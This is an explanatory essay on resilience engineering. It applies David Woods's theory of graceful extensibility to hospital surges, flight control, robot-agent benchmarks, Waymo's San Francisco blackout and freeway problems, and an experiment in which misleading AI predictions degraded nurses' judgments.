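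The example also understates the harm of calling late for extra staff, because it assumes that crowding doesn't slow anyone down. If staff treat four fewer patients an hour once the waiting room overflows, the department can treat only 32 an hour even with the extra staff. That is exactly as many as arrive, so the backlog stays at about 67 for as long as arrivals stay that high. If the department had called early, it would never have overflowed and would have recovered fully.

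Any operations researcher could do this calculation without a new theory if given the arrival rate and the delay, but nobody in Taiwan had those numbers. Managers had to decide from a news report or the first two severely burned patients. Acting early also means acting on false alarms, like the one that led Wan Fang to prepare its lobby. That mistake did little harm, but a hospital that emptied its operating theatres after every alarming news report would harm the patients whose operations it cancelled. The theory explains why waiting for certainty is dangerous, but it gives no rule for how many false alarms are worth tolerating.

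The same calculation applies to any shared pool of helpers, including the remote staff who assisted Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

### Three ways that adaptive systems fail

In 2011, Woods and his colleague Matthieu Branlat described three patterns in how adaptive systems break down.

Decompensation happens when people exhaust their capacity to adapt because problems grow faster than they can respond. The late call in the example is one case. Decompensation is hard to spot because the unit's extra effort hides the trouble for a while, as the autopilot's corrections did on the China Airlines 747. A department can look stable while its staff skip breaks and use up the last of the ointment. Monitoring how hard the unit is working, as well as its results, can therefore give an earlier warning.

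Units work at cross-purposes when each does something sensible for itself that makes things worse overall. Two fire crews can do this by spraying a burning building from opposite sides and driving the fire towards each other. At Mackay Memorial, putting off the burn ointment freed space in the emergency department but contributed to an ointment shortage later. A young doctor from another department foresaw the shortage and asked suppliers for an urgent delivery. The aims of the emergency operation centre and the hospitals also differed, as the centre had to find a hospital for every victim, while senior managers at the overloaded hospitals phoned to ask it to send no more.

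The remaining pattern is persisting with behaviour that used to work after conditions have changed. NASA did this when it kept treating foam strikes as a repair job. Woods told Increment how clinicians had to avoid the same mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing guidelines called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen, and clinicians had to work out whether putting such patients on ventilators quickly was still right.

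These patterns overlap. A department that sticks to its old registration system may fall behind and decompensate, and its neighbours may then refuse to help in order to protect themselves. Investigators could probably find all of these patterns in any large failure, so finding one afterwards proves little. The patterns are more useful before an accident, as things to look for in a drill. For example, a hospital can check whether its early warning depends on beds being full, or whether two departments' emergency plans rely on the same spare nurses.

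### How far the theory can be tested

Woods derives the proto-theorems informally, and he has not defined terms such as "adaptive capacity" precisely enough for a mathematical proof. Some of them also need more than his two assumptions, that resources are finite and change is constant. A rich hospital in a quiet town could have enough spare beds for everything that happens before it closes, so these assumptions do not guarantee that demand will ever exceed its capacity. To rule out such a hospital, Woods also needs his claim that pressure to be efficient gradually uses up spare capacity, which is an observation about organisations. His claim that units usually misjudge their capacity is also an observation, and a particular hospital could be an exception.

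Woods nevertheless claims, in the abstract of a lecture to the IEEE CSS, a professional society of control engineers, that all adaptive systems, at every scale, must have graceful extensibility. He calls this a fundamental discovery. The claim risks becoming circular. If researchers decide whether a hospital had graceful extensibility by looking at whether it survived or collapsed, no outcome could count against the theory. To test it, they would have to measure each hospital's graceful extensibility first and then see which hospitals coped better.

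Chuang and colleagues measured overload, but only afterwards. Their load index is the rise in patients up to the peak, divided by the number of 15-minute intervals the rise took. At Mackay Memorial, the number of patients rose from 43 to 88 over nine intervals, giving an index of 5. Taipei Hospital scored 3, Wan Fang 2.75 and Shuang Ho 1.33. The index shows how fast patient numbers rose, which is useful for designing realistic drills, but it doesn't measure how far a hospital could have extended its capacity.

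Comparing the hospitals also doesn't settle whether acting early helped. Taipei Hospital sounded its alarm before the first victims arrived and was overloaded for three hours. Mackay Memorial sounded its alarm after treating two severe cases and was overloaded for five hours. This difference fits the theory, but Mackay Memorial also received twice as many victims, received them sooner and was already full when they began to arrive.

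Moerman (2022) made a first attempt to test the theory, using the Fyra V250, a Dutch and Belgian high-speed train. The operators introduced it in December 2012 after years of delay and withdrew all the trains in January 2013, when one lost a base plate because of ice. Moerman broke the proto-theorems down into 24 patterns and found 21 of them in documents about the project.

This support is weaker than it sounds. The study covered a single case already known to have failed, and one researcher did all the coding. Poor coordination and excessive optimism about a large project would also fit many other theories. The three patterns that Moerman did not fully find matter more because they are the theory's most distinctive ideas: capacity for manoeuvre, the idea that risk depends on how much of that capacity remains, and the distinction between normal capacity and the capacity to stretch. Moerman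 reasonably explains the absence of the first by noting that nobody can yet measure it, but this also means that the most important part of the theory went untested.

### Measuring room to manoeuvre in an aircraft

Capacity for manoeuvre is easier to measure in a machine whose limits are known. Amir Farjadian and Anuradha Annaswamy, who are control engineers, worked with Woods to build the idea into flight control. An autopilot steers by moving surfaces such as elevators, and each surface can move only so far. Its remaining capacity is the maximum deflection minus the size of the present one:

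capacity for manoeuvre = u_max − |u|

If an elevator can move 25 degrees and the autopilot is already holding it at 20, only 5 degrees remain, though the aircraft may be flying level. If damage then requires another 10 degrees, the elevator saturates and the autopilot can no longer keep the aircraft level.

Farjadian, Annaswamy and Woods use this quantity to share work between pilot and autopilot after something goes wrong. The autopilot adapts to the changed aircraft, while the pilot monitors the remaining capacity and makes the larger decisions. The aircraft can follow its intended path less exactly to keep some control in reserve. In simulations, the design let the autopilot take over again smoothly after an anomaly.

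A display of the remaining capacity would have shown the China Airlines crew in 1985 that their autopilot was running out of control authority, well before it had none left. Such a display makes automation more observable where Woods and Sarter found it least observable.

The measure works because an elevator has one limit, in known units, that an engineer can look up. An emergency department has many limits, which change as people improvise. Before the explosion, no sensible estimate of Mackay Memorial's capacity would have included its shower rooms. The flight-control version also covers only problems that show up as movement of the controls. Measuring the stabiliser's remaining travel would not have revealed that MCAS was acting on a false reading.

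### Measuring resilience in household robots

In August 2026, researchers in China and Singapore published resilience measures for AI agents that control robots. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) quantifies three of Woods's four meanings of resilience and leaves out the fourth, sustained adaptability, because it is harder to observe during a task. The researchers tested ten methods on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding and moving objects. They disturbed the objects and reworded the instructions, at different levels of severity.

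They measure rebound by the extra work an agent needs to get back on track:

C = (1 ÷ W) × Σ (Δτ ÷ τ*) × g

The sum runs over every step from the disturbance to the recovery. Δτ is how long the step took, τ* is how long it normally takes, and g is how far the agent's planning, movement and lost progress exceed what is normal at that stage. A step that takes twice as long as usual counts double. Dividing by W, the amount of work normally remaining at the point when the disturbance happened, makes long and short tasks comparable.

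They replace robustness with a measure of stability, β, which is the largest change in how erratically the agent behaves, divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it. An agent with a high β may replan repeatedly because someone rephrased a request.

For graceful extensibility, the researchers first compare the agent with five minimum requirements, covering progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. Each comparison gives a ratio r, which is at least 1 if the agent meets the requirement. They then average the K lowest ratios at each stress level λ, which runs from 0 to 1:

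M(λ) = (r₁ + … + r_K) ÷ K − 1

The agent's stress capacity, λ*, is the highest stress level at which M is still zero or more.

The measures do reveal differences that success rates hide. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed 56.3 and 55.8 per cent of the tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's only 11.9. Across the experiments, disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. No method was best at everything:

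| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability β (lower is better) | Stress capacity λ* (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

Improving one quality often worsened another. To raise graceful extensibility, the researchers added a monitor that detected when an agent was stuck waiting or repeating itself, and instructed it to do something productive or stop. Completion under stress rose from 83 to 92 per cent, but recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. Woods also expects trade-offs, but mainly a different one, between efficiency in normal conditions and the ability to stretch.

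Stress capacity can be misleading. CycleVLA failed more than three-quarters of the tasks, yet its stress capacity was over three times AgentEvolver's. The score depends on where the researchers set their minimum requirements, and a method can meet low requirements and still perform badly. Averaging can also hide a failure. If the two lowest ratios are 0.9 for safety and 1.2 for progress, M is 0.05 and the agent passes despite breaking the safety requirement. The researchers also have a stricter check, which fails an agent that misses any one requirement, but they don't use it to calculate stress capacity. A developer deciding how much authority to give a robot should use the stricter check.

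The larger problem is that these measures capture how an agent's performance degrades under stresses the researchers chose. The researchers describe graceful extensibility as performance that declines gradually instead of collapsing, which engineers usually call graceful degradation. Woods's definition is more demanding because it requires the unit to gain capacity it did not have before. Taipei Hospital, for example, found surgeons, space and ointment that had not been part of its emergency department an hour earlier. The monitor that breaks an agent out of a loop helps the agent use its existing abilities better, but it does not give it new ones.

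Researchers have to choose some disturbances for any experiment, and those can still surprise the agent. To bring their tests closer to Woods's idea, they could keep some kinds of disturbance secret from the agents' developers and combine disturbances that developers have seen only separately. They could also give the agent a source of help that takes time to arrive, such as a person or a second robot, and record how much capacity the agent had left when it asked. An agent that asked only after it was stuck would score badly even if it eventually finished the task, like the emergency manager who calls three hours late but eventually clears the queue.

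Woods (2025) wants designers of AI agent networks to go in this direction, and lists adapting before saturation among promising developments. Some of an agent's limits are easy to count, such as its remaining time, budget or memory. The agent could report these to its supervisor and other agents, much as the flight-control design reports how much further an elevator can move. Reporting that it is approaching the limits of what it understands would be much harder, since even experienced doctors in Taiwan found it hard to judge how close their department was to its limit.

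## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, but a car that is unsure can send a question to a remote employee and wait for the answer. Requesting help when unsure is one of the abilities Woods wants AI agents to have. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city, and the cars sent more questions than the staff could promptly answer.

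### From the substation fire to the suspension

At 1:04 p.m. an electrical arc started a fire in a substation at 8th and Mission Streets. According to Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an investigation that the utility PG&E commissioned, more than 120,000 customers had no power at the peak. KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025) places the peak at about 4 p.m., when PG&E shut equipment down so that firefighters could work safely.

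In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says the first traffic signals went dark at noon, an hour before the fire, without explaining the difference. It also says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. However, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted on behalf of the agency and the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that the first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo in the way. Firefighters had to move it before other units could get through.

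At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. It kept taking passengers, and at 4 p.m. it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city. At about 5 p.m. the cars began requesting help far more often than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the intersections.

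An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters left for a burning building in Chinatown, and another Waymo blocked one of the units on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later. By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the same car, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Between 3 and 8 p.m. dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

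Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The city received the most reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 p.m., because ending new bookings did not clear the cars already on the streets. Mission Local (2025) received the company's announcement a little after 7 p.m. and described groups of up to five Waymos stalled at corners in the rain. At 8:24 p.m. Waymo's co-chief executive texted Lurie that all the locations he had reported were clear. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out. PG&E reconnected the last customers at 4:31 a.m. on Tuesday (PG&E, 2025).

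Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though it cautions that some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo blocked a bus or tram, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true numbers were much higher, because staff had more urgent things to do than file reports.

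### Why the cars waited

The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers must by law. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the outage began, that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited until someone replied. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog.

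Remote staff respond to requests from the cars with advice, which the software can accept or reject. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the step had worked well in smaller outages.

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported them by blaming some delays on the outage's effect on "local connectivity", in a statement reproduced in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* The company's later filing mentions only the volume of requests. Neither account explains why the trouble came at 5 p.m. The outage had peaked about an hour earlier and night was falling, but Waymo does not say whether either mattered.

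### When every car asks at once

A safeguard can seem more than adequate on ordinary days and still fail in a blackout. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company runs 1,000 robotaxis with 20 remote staff, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car normally sends one request every two hours, the staff receive about eight requests a minute (1,000 ÷ 120), which keeps about eight of the 20 busy.

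If the cars run into unrelated problems, the number of requests varies only a little. More than 20 would arrive in the same minute by chance about once every four days, and the staff would clear the extra requests a minute later.

Now suppose that a blackout makes every car send a request after each five minutes of driving. At first the cars send up to 200 requests a minute, ten times what the staff can answer. The queue stops growing eventually, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles at:

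wait = (cars × minutes per request ÷ staff) − minutes of driving between requests

wait = (1,000 × 1 ÷ 20) − 5 = 45 minutes

The staff answer 20 cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one answer every 50 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 45, including the minute the answer takes. At any moment, about 900 cars are standing still.

| Driving time between requests | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
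|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 minute | 8 |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 16 |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 900 |

Requests for help can double without visibly affecting the waiting time. But once each car needs help more often than about every 50 minutes, the staff can't keep up and the fleet comes to a halt. A manager who also tracked how many staff were busy would have some warning.

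Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 would still leave a 20-minute wait, and the company would need about 167 to avoid a queue altogether. Cutting needless requests works better than hiring. If the software could settle nine in ten requests itself, each car would need help only once every 50 minutes of driving, and the original 20 staff could just about keep up. This is a good argument for the kind of software fix Waymo chose.

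The invented example's staffing is close to Waymo's. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) gives about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The real evening was much milder than the example, with about two long stops per car over 11 hours. But the example omits that a stopped car can block other cars, which may then need help too.

The same arithmetic applies to any company that runs many copies of one AI model and has a small team to handle their requests for help. A few people can support many copies if the copies get stuck for unrelated reasons, but if all the copies depend on one service and it fails, the requests will all come at the same time.

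### A management failure or a design failure

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as cars began to have trouble.

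The timeline partly supports him. Firefighters had moved a Waymo more than three and a half hours before the suspension, and the company's own facilities had been without power for almost three hours. There had also been an earlier warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

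But stopping early would have left more people without a way home, because train and tram services had also cut back that day. Waymo's managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted riders to finish their trips. PG&E had also been too optimistic about when the power would return, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing. A company that withdraws its cars at every local power cut will often do so unnecessarily. Once requests surged at 5 p.m., however, the case for waiting another 55 minutes was weak.

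Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society) that the industry has poor methods for sorting requests when there are more than staff can handle. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue to confirm it. If he is right, the fleet was working at cross-purposes in Woods's sense, because each car waited in order to be safe and together they jammed the streets.

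Engineers class a car as "level 4" if it can reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith also thinks that a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person to be available to take over.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and said its cars could have cleared the jams if they had been free to act without the extra check by remote staff. The 7,000 successful crossings make this plausible. But neither Waymo's blog post nor its filing reports how often remote staff had stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how useful the check was.

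Waymo says that the outage was extraordinary in scale and that the dark signals themselves caused most of the gridlock. It also concedes that it was still adjusting its confirmation rules to the size of its fleet, which is close to Koopman's point. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that "this is not an edge case," because California loses power all the time. Smith and his colleague Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote staff. The blackout is therefore a poor example of an event that nobody could have listed in advance, as are the foam on Columbia and the single sensor on the 737 MAX.

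### What Waymo's fix covers

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to deal with blackouts. Staff can now mark a region as without power, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns managers when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, the company said it had also trained more hotline staff and begun to sort operational problems by priority.

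Marking a blackout region gives cars more authority to cross intersections without a person's approval. This makes the fleet more robust against blackouts and probably would have prevented much of the trouble in December, but it would do little for a car that met rubble, smoke or a fallen power line after an earthquake. The alert is nearly as narrow, because a surge of questions about anything other than traffic signals might not trigger it. An alert based on how many remote staff were busy would detect a surge from any cause.

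Sorting requests by priority is more general, and so is the spare staffing that city supervisors asked for. Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to draw on a much larger workforce in emergencies. SFCTA records that the company declined to say when it would increase capacity. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, and both she and Koopman think companies should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

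The change that would help most in an unforeseen emergency, and the one Smith's argument supports, is making sure a car can always leave the traffic lane before it waits for help. A long queue for help would then inconvenience riders but rarely delay an ambulance. This would work whatever had caused the queue, even if the mobile network were down. It is harder to build than a blackout marker, because a car in a jammed street may have nowhere to go.

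California's regulators have addressed part of the problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, which must then leave it. The rules also set standards for remote staff. Ordering every car out of an area could cause a surge of requests to those staff, so companies would need to test that too.

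The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses Waymo's passenger service, asked the company in May 2026 how it would protect riders and the public in a major disruption. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion across more of the state that August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in its objection that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff replied that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV.

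### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo's other major problem in 2026 was roadworks. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the company issued the fleet's sixth recall, covering about 4,000 cars, after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. Cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into active work areas. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May and resumed them in late July, after software updates.

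Just over three months later, on 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

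On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It found an "imminent hazard" to public safety because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

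Lane closures are among the most predictable hazards on a freeway, so this case calls for hazard analysis more than a theory of surprise. It is also a reason to be cautious about trusting a fix, because the July updates followed 13 known incidents and two months without freeway service but did not prevent the November incidents. The DMV now wants more than a repair of the latest fault. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

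The bar also reflects the fact that Waymo's cars share their software. If a human driver ignores a closure, the state can suspend that driver's licence, but a flaw that shows up in three Waymo cars may be present in all of them, so taking the whole fleet off the freeway is a reasonable response.

### Safer on average, brittle together

Waymo's ordinary safety record is very good. In September 2026 the company reported that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

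A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

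The blackout and the freeway incidents do not contradict this record. A crash rate does not include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because a stopped car blocked its way. The rate also averages over millions of miles, nearly all of them driven on days when the lights were working, so one bad evening hardly changes it.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. Imagine 1,000 human drivers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of stalling on any given day. About ten stall each day, rarely more than 25, and other traffic goes around them. Now imagine 1,000 robotaxis that all stall on one day in 500 and run perfectly on the rest. They average two stalls a day, a fifth of the human average. But when they all stall together, they block streets across the city, probably on a day when fire engines need to get through.

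Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and human drivers also get in each other's way when the lights go out. Shared software also has advantages, because Waymo could correct how every car handles blackouts at once, whereas human drivers each have to learn for themselves. It could also order its whole fleet off the freeways. The crash figures are a strong reason to want more robotaxis for everyday driving, but they are little help in judging how many a city can safely have on its streets during an earthquake. The risk in an earthquake grows with the size of the fleet.

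San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to make companies test them in exercises with city agencies. Koopman thinks Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its test sites, with city officials invited. A useful drill would switch off the signals, disconnect some of the remote staff, make many cars need help at once, and count how many were still in a traffic lane two minutes later. In February 2026 the city could not work out that number for the December blackout, because Waymo treated the location and length of its cars' stops as confidential.

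## Nurses using AI predictions: testing people and AI together

An average can obscure harm to hospital patients, just as Waymo's crash rate doesn't show one bad evening. In June 2025, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published an experiment in npj Digital Medicine in which nurses and nursing students judged patients with help from an AI that could only advise them. Accurate predictions improved the participants' judgments, but misleading predictions made them much worse.

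### The experiment

The participants were 12 licensed nurses and 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the task as monitoring patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. To show good judgement, they had to give high ratings to patients in an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

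Every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

- nothing;
- a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, given as a percentage and a solid red bar;
- annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' essay in AI Frontiers, gives their main results. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

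A loss of more than 100 per cent is possible because the researchers measure each change against the gap between people's unaided ratings of emergencies and other cases. In an invented example, unaided participants rate emergency patients at 7 on average and other patients at 4, a gap of three points. A 60 per cent gain would move a rating 1.8 points in the right direction, while a 100 per cent loss would move it three points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient would get a 4, the average for other patients. With a 120 per cent loss, the emergency patient would get a 3.4 and seem safer than the typical non-emergency patient.

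The participants and the algorithm had different strengths, which is the usual argument for pairing them. The algorithm did badly on some cases that people found easy on their own, but when those cases came with a misleading prediction, people got them wrong too. Participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how people interpreted the patient's data, which resembles the sense-making explanation of surprises in the cockpit. They do not think people were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. If the researchers are right, telling nurses to be more careful will not help much.

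### Why explanations did not help

Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction, although they should have let participants check it against the evidence. Rayo told Ohio State University that the red bar "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had the same kinds of helpful and harmful effects as predictions, but the effects were smaller.

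*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) ranks technology by how assertive it is. The least assertive kind shows data without comment. More assertive kinds highlight information, recommend something, interrupt the user, block the user's work or take over completely. The annotations highlighted information and the red bar made a recommendation, and the more assertive display did more good and more harm. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to make technology only as assertive as the job requires.

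They also want displays to show when automation's model of the situation is wrong, even if the automation cannot detect this itself. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to set off a hospital alarm repeatedly. If the display shows the runner's usual heart rate beside the alarm, a nurse can see that the threshold is wrong for this patient. This is a sensible way to handle literal-minded automation because it does not require the machine to detect its own mistake.

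Jalaeian and colleagues drew their fourteen design rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners, but they accept that the rules still need testing. Under two of the rules, designers should explain how the system makes decisions, but the nursing experiment gives little reason to expect such explanations to protect anyone. However, annotations are only one kind of explanation, and they might have had more effect if the prediction had been less dominant.

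### How far the result applies

The experiment used only ten cases, which is a small sample even if many people judge each one. Most participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether professionals would do much better. Participants used one style of display and gave ratings instead of treating patients. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient, ask a colleague or check again in ten minutes, and any of these might expose a bad prediction. The experiment also does not show how often an AI in a hospital would be this misleading.

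The researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience and write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites related evidence from doctors. In that study, physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40 per cent worse than those who received accurate advice, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI or a human colleague made no difference. The problem of bad advice therefore predates AI, but an AI can give the same bad advice in every hospital that uses it.

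### What an average hides

Take 60 per cent as the gain from a good prediction and 110 per cent as the loss from a misleading one. If the AI misleads nurses about one patient in ten, the average effect is:

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110 = +43 per cent

A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the system. The average stays positive until the AI is misleading for about 35 per cent of patients. Real predictions are seldom as good or as bad as these extremes, so the actual effects would be smaller, but an average would still hide the harm.

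The calculation also gives all changes in judgement equal weight. Suppose that, for the same change in rating, a misleading prediction does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good. The AI would then do more harm than good if it misled nurses about more than 2.7 per cent of patients.

Testing the AI alone also doesn't show whether nurses would have made the same mistakes without it. Imagine that nurses on their own misjudge 10 patients in 100. Tools A and B each misjudge five, so both score 95 per cent, and the nurses always follow them. Tool A's five are patients the nurses would have misjudged anyway, so nobody is worse off. Tool B's five are patients the nurses would have judged correctly, so it corrects ten mistakes and adds five new ones. A better display might help nurses catch Tool B's mistakes, but with Tool A they have no better judgement of their own to rely on.

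A test can also leave out dangers that nobody asked the AI to look for. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening problem. The models mentioned the other problem almost every time when told to report everything significant, but in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule. A test that scored only the nodule work-up would have missed these omissions. The cases were artificial, the models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and one leading model in Shin's wider set kept reporting dangers even when told to focus on the nodule. The problem is also fairly easy to remedy. In a test on 24 cases, a separate model with an open-ended instruction found everything the focused answers had left out.

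### Testing people and AI together

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that developers should meet two minimum requirements before using AI where lives are at stake. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) summarises them: test people and AI together, and include cases where the AI performs anywhere from strongly to very poorly. Their method for doing so, Joint Activity Testing, has roughly these steps:

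1. Collect cases with known outcomes that range from easy to very hard, and find out how well the AI does on each.
2. Have the intended users work through them with and without the AI.
3. Plot the joint performance against the difficulty of the cases, instead of averaging it.
4. Look for places where performance drops suddenly, which indicate brittleness.
5. Change the design so that users can recognise and recover from a bad output, then test again.

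Testers have to look for the AI's failures deliberately, because a small random sample of patients may include none. If a tool gives misleading predictions for one patient in ten, a random set of ten patients will contain no misleading prediction about 35 per cent of the time. If it does so for one in a hundred, the figure rises to about 90 per cent.

The last step differs from the usual practice of fixing each failure that a test reveals. Morey, Rayo and Woods object that every test misses some weaknesses and that a fix can introduce new ones. They are right that fixes are not enough, as Waymo's trouble with freeway closures showed. But known failures are still worth fixing, because users then have fewer bad predictions to recover from.

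Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* traces the method to a 2020 paper on predicting graceful extensibility, which is an ambitious aim. The university's page offering the method for commercial use advertises predictions beyond the tested conditions. This is hard to reconcile with resilience engineering's own view that surprises are dangerous because they break the model behind a prediction. A curve that falls steeply at the edge of the tested range is a useful warning, but a gentle curve does not rule out a worse drop beyond it. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of research on people working with intelligent machines, calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive".

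The main practical objection to testing people and AI together is cost. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out that most AI needs many test cases, while people can work through only a few. Tests with people also tend to come late in development, when changes are difficult. The nursing experiment produced about 4,620 ratings but covered only ten patients, whereas an automated test can run an algorithm on thousands. Most of the laboratory's earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants. Developers can save money by using automated tests to find the AI's worst mistakes, then showing those cases to people. The researchers are also writing software and a guide to make the tests quicker.

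### Better breast screening with AI

A very large trial in Sweden shows that people and AI can do better together in routine use. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each mammogram in one group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

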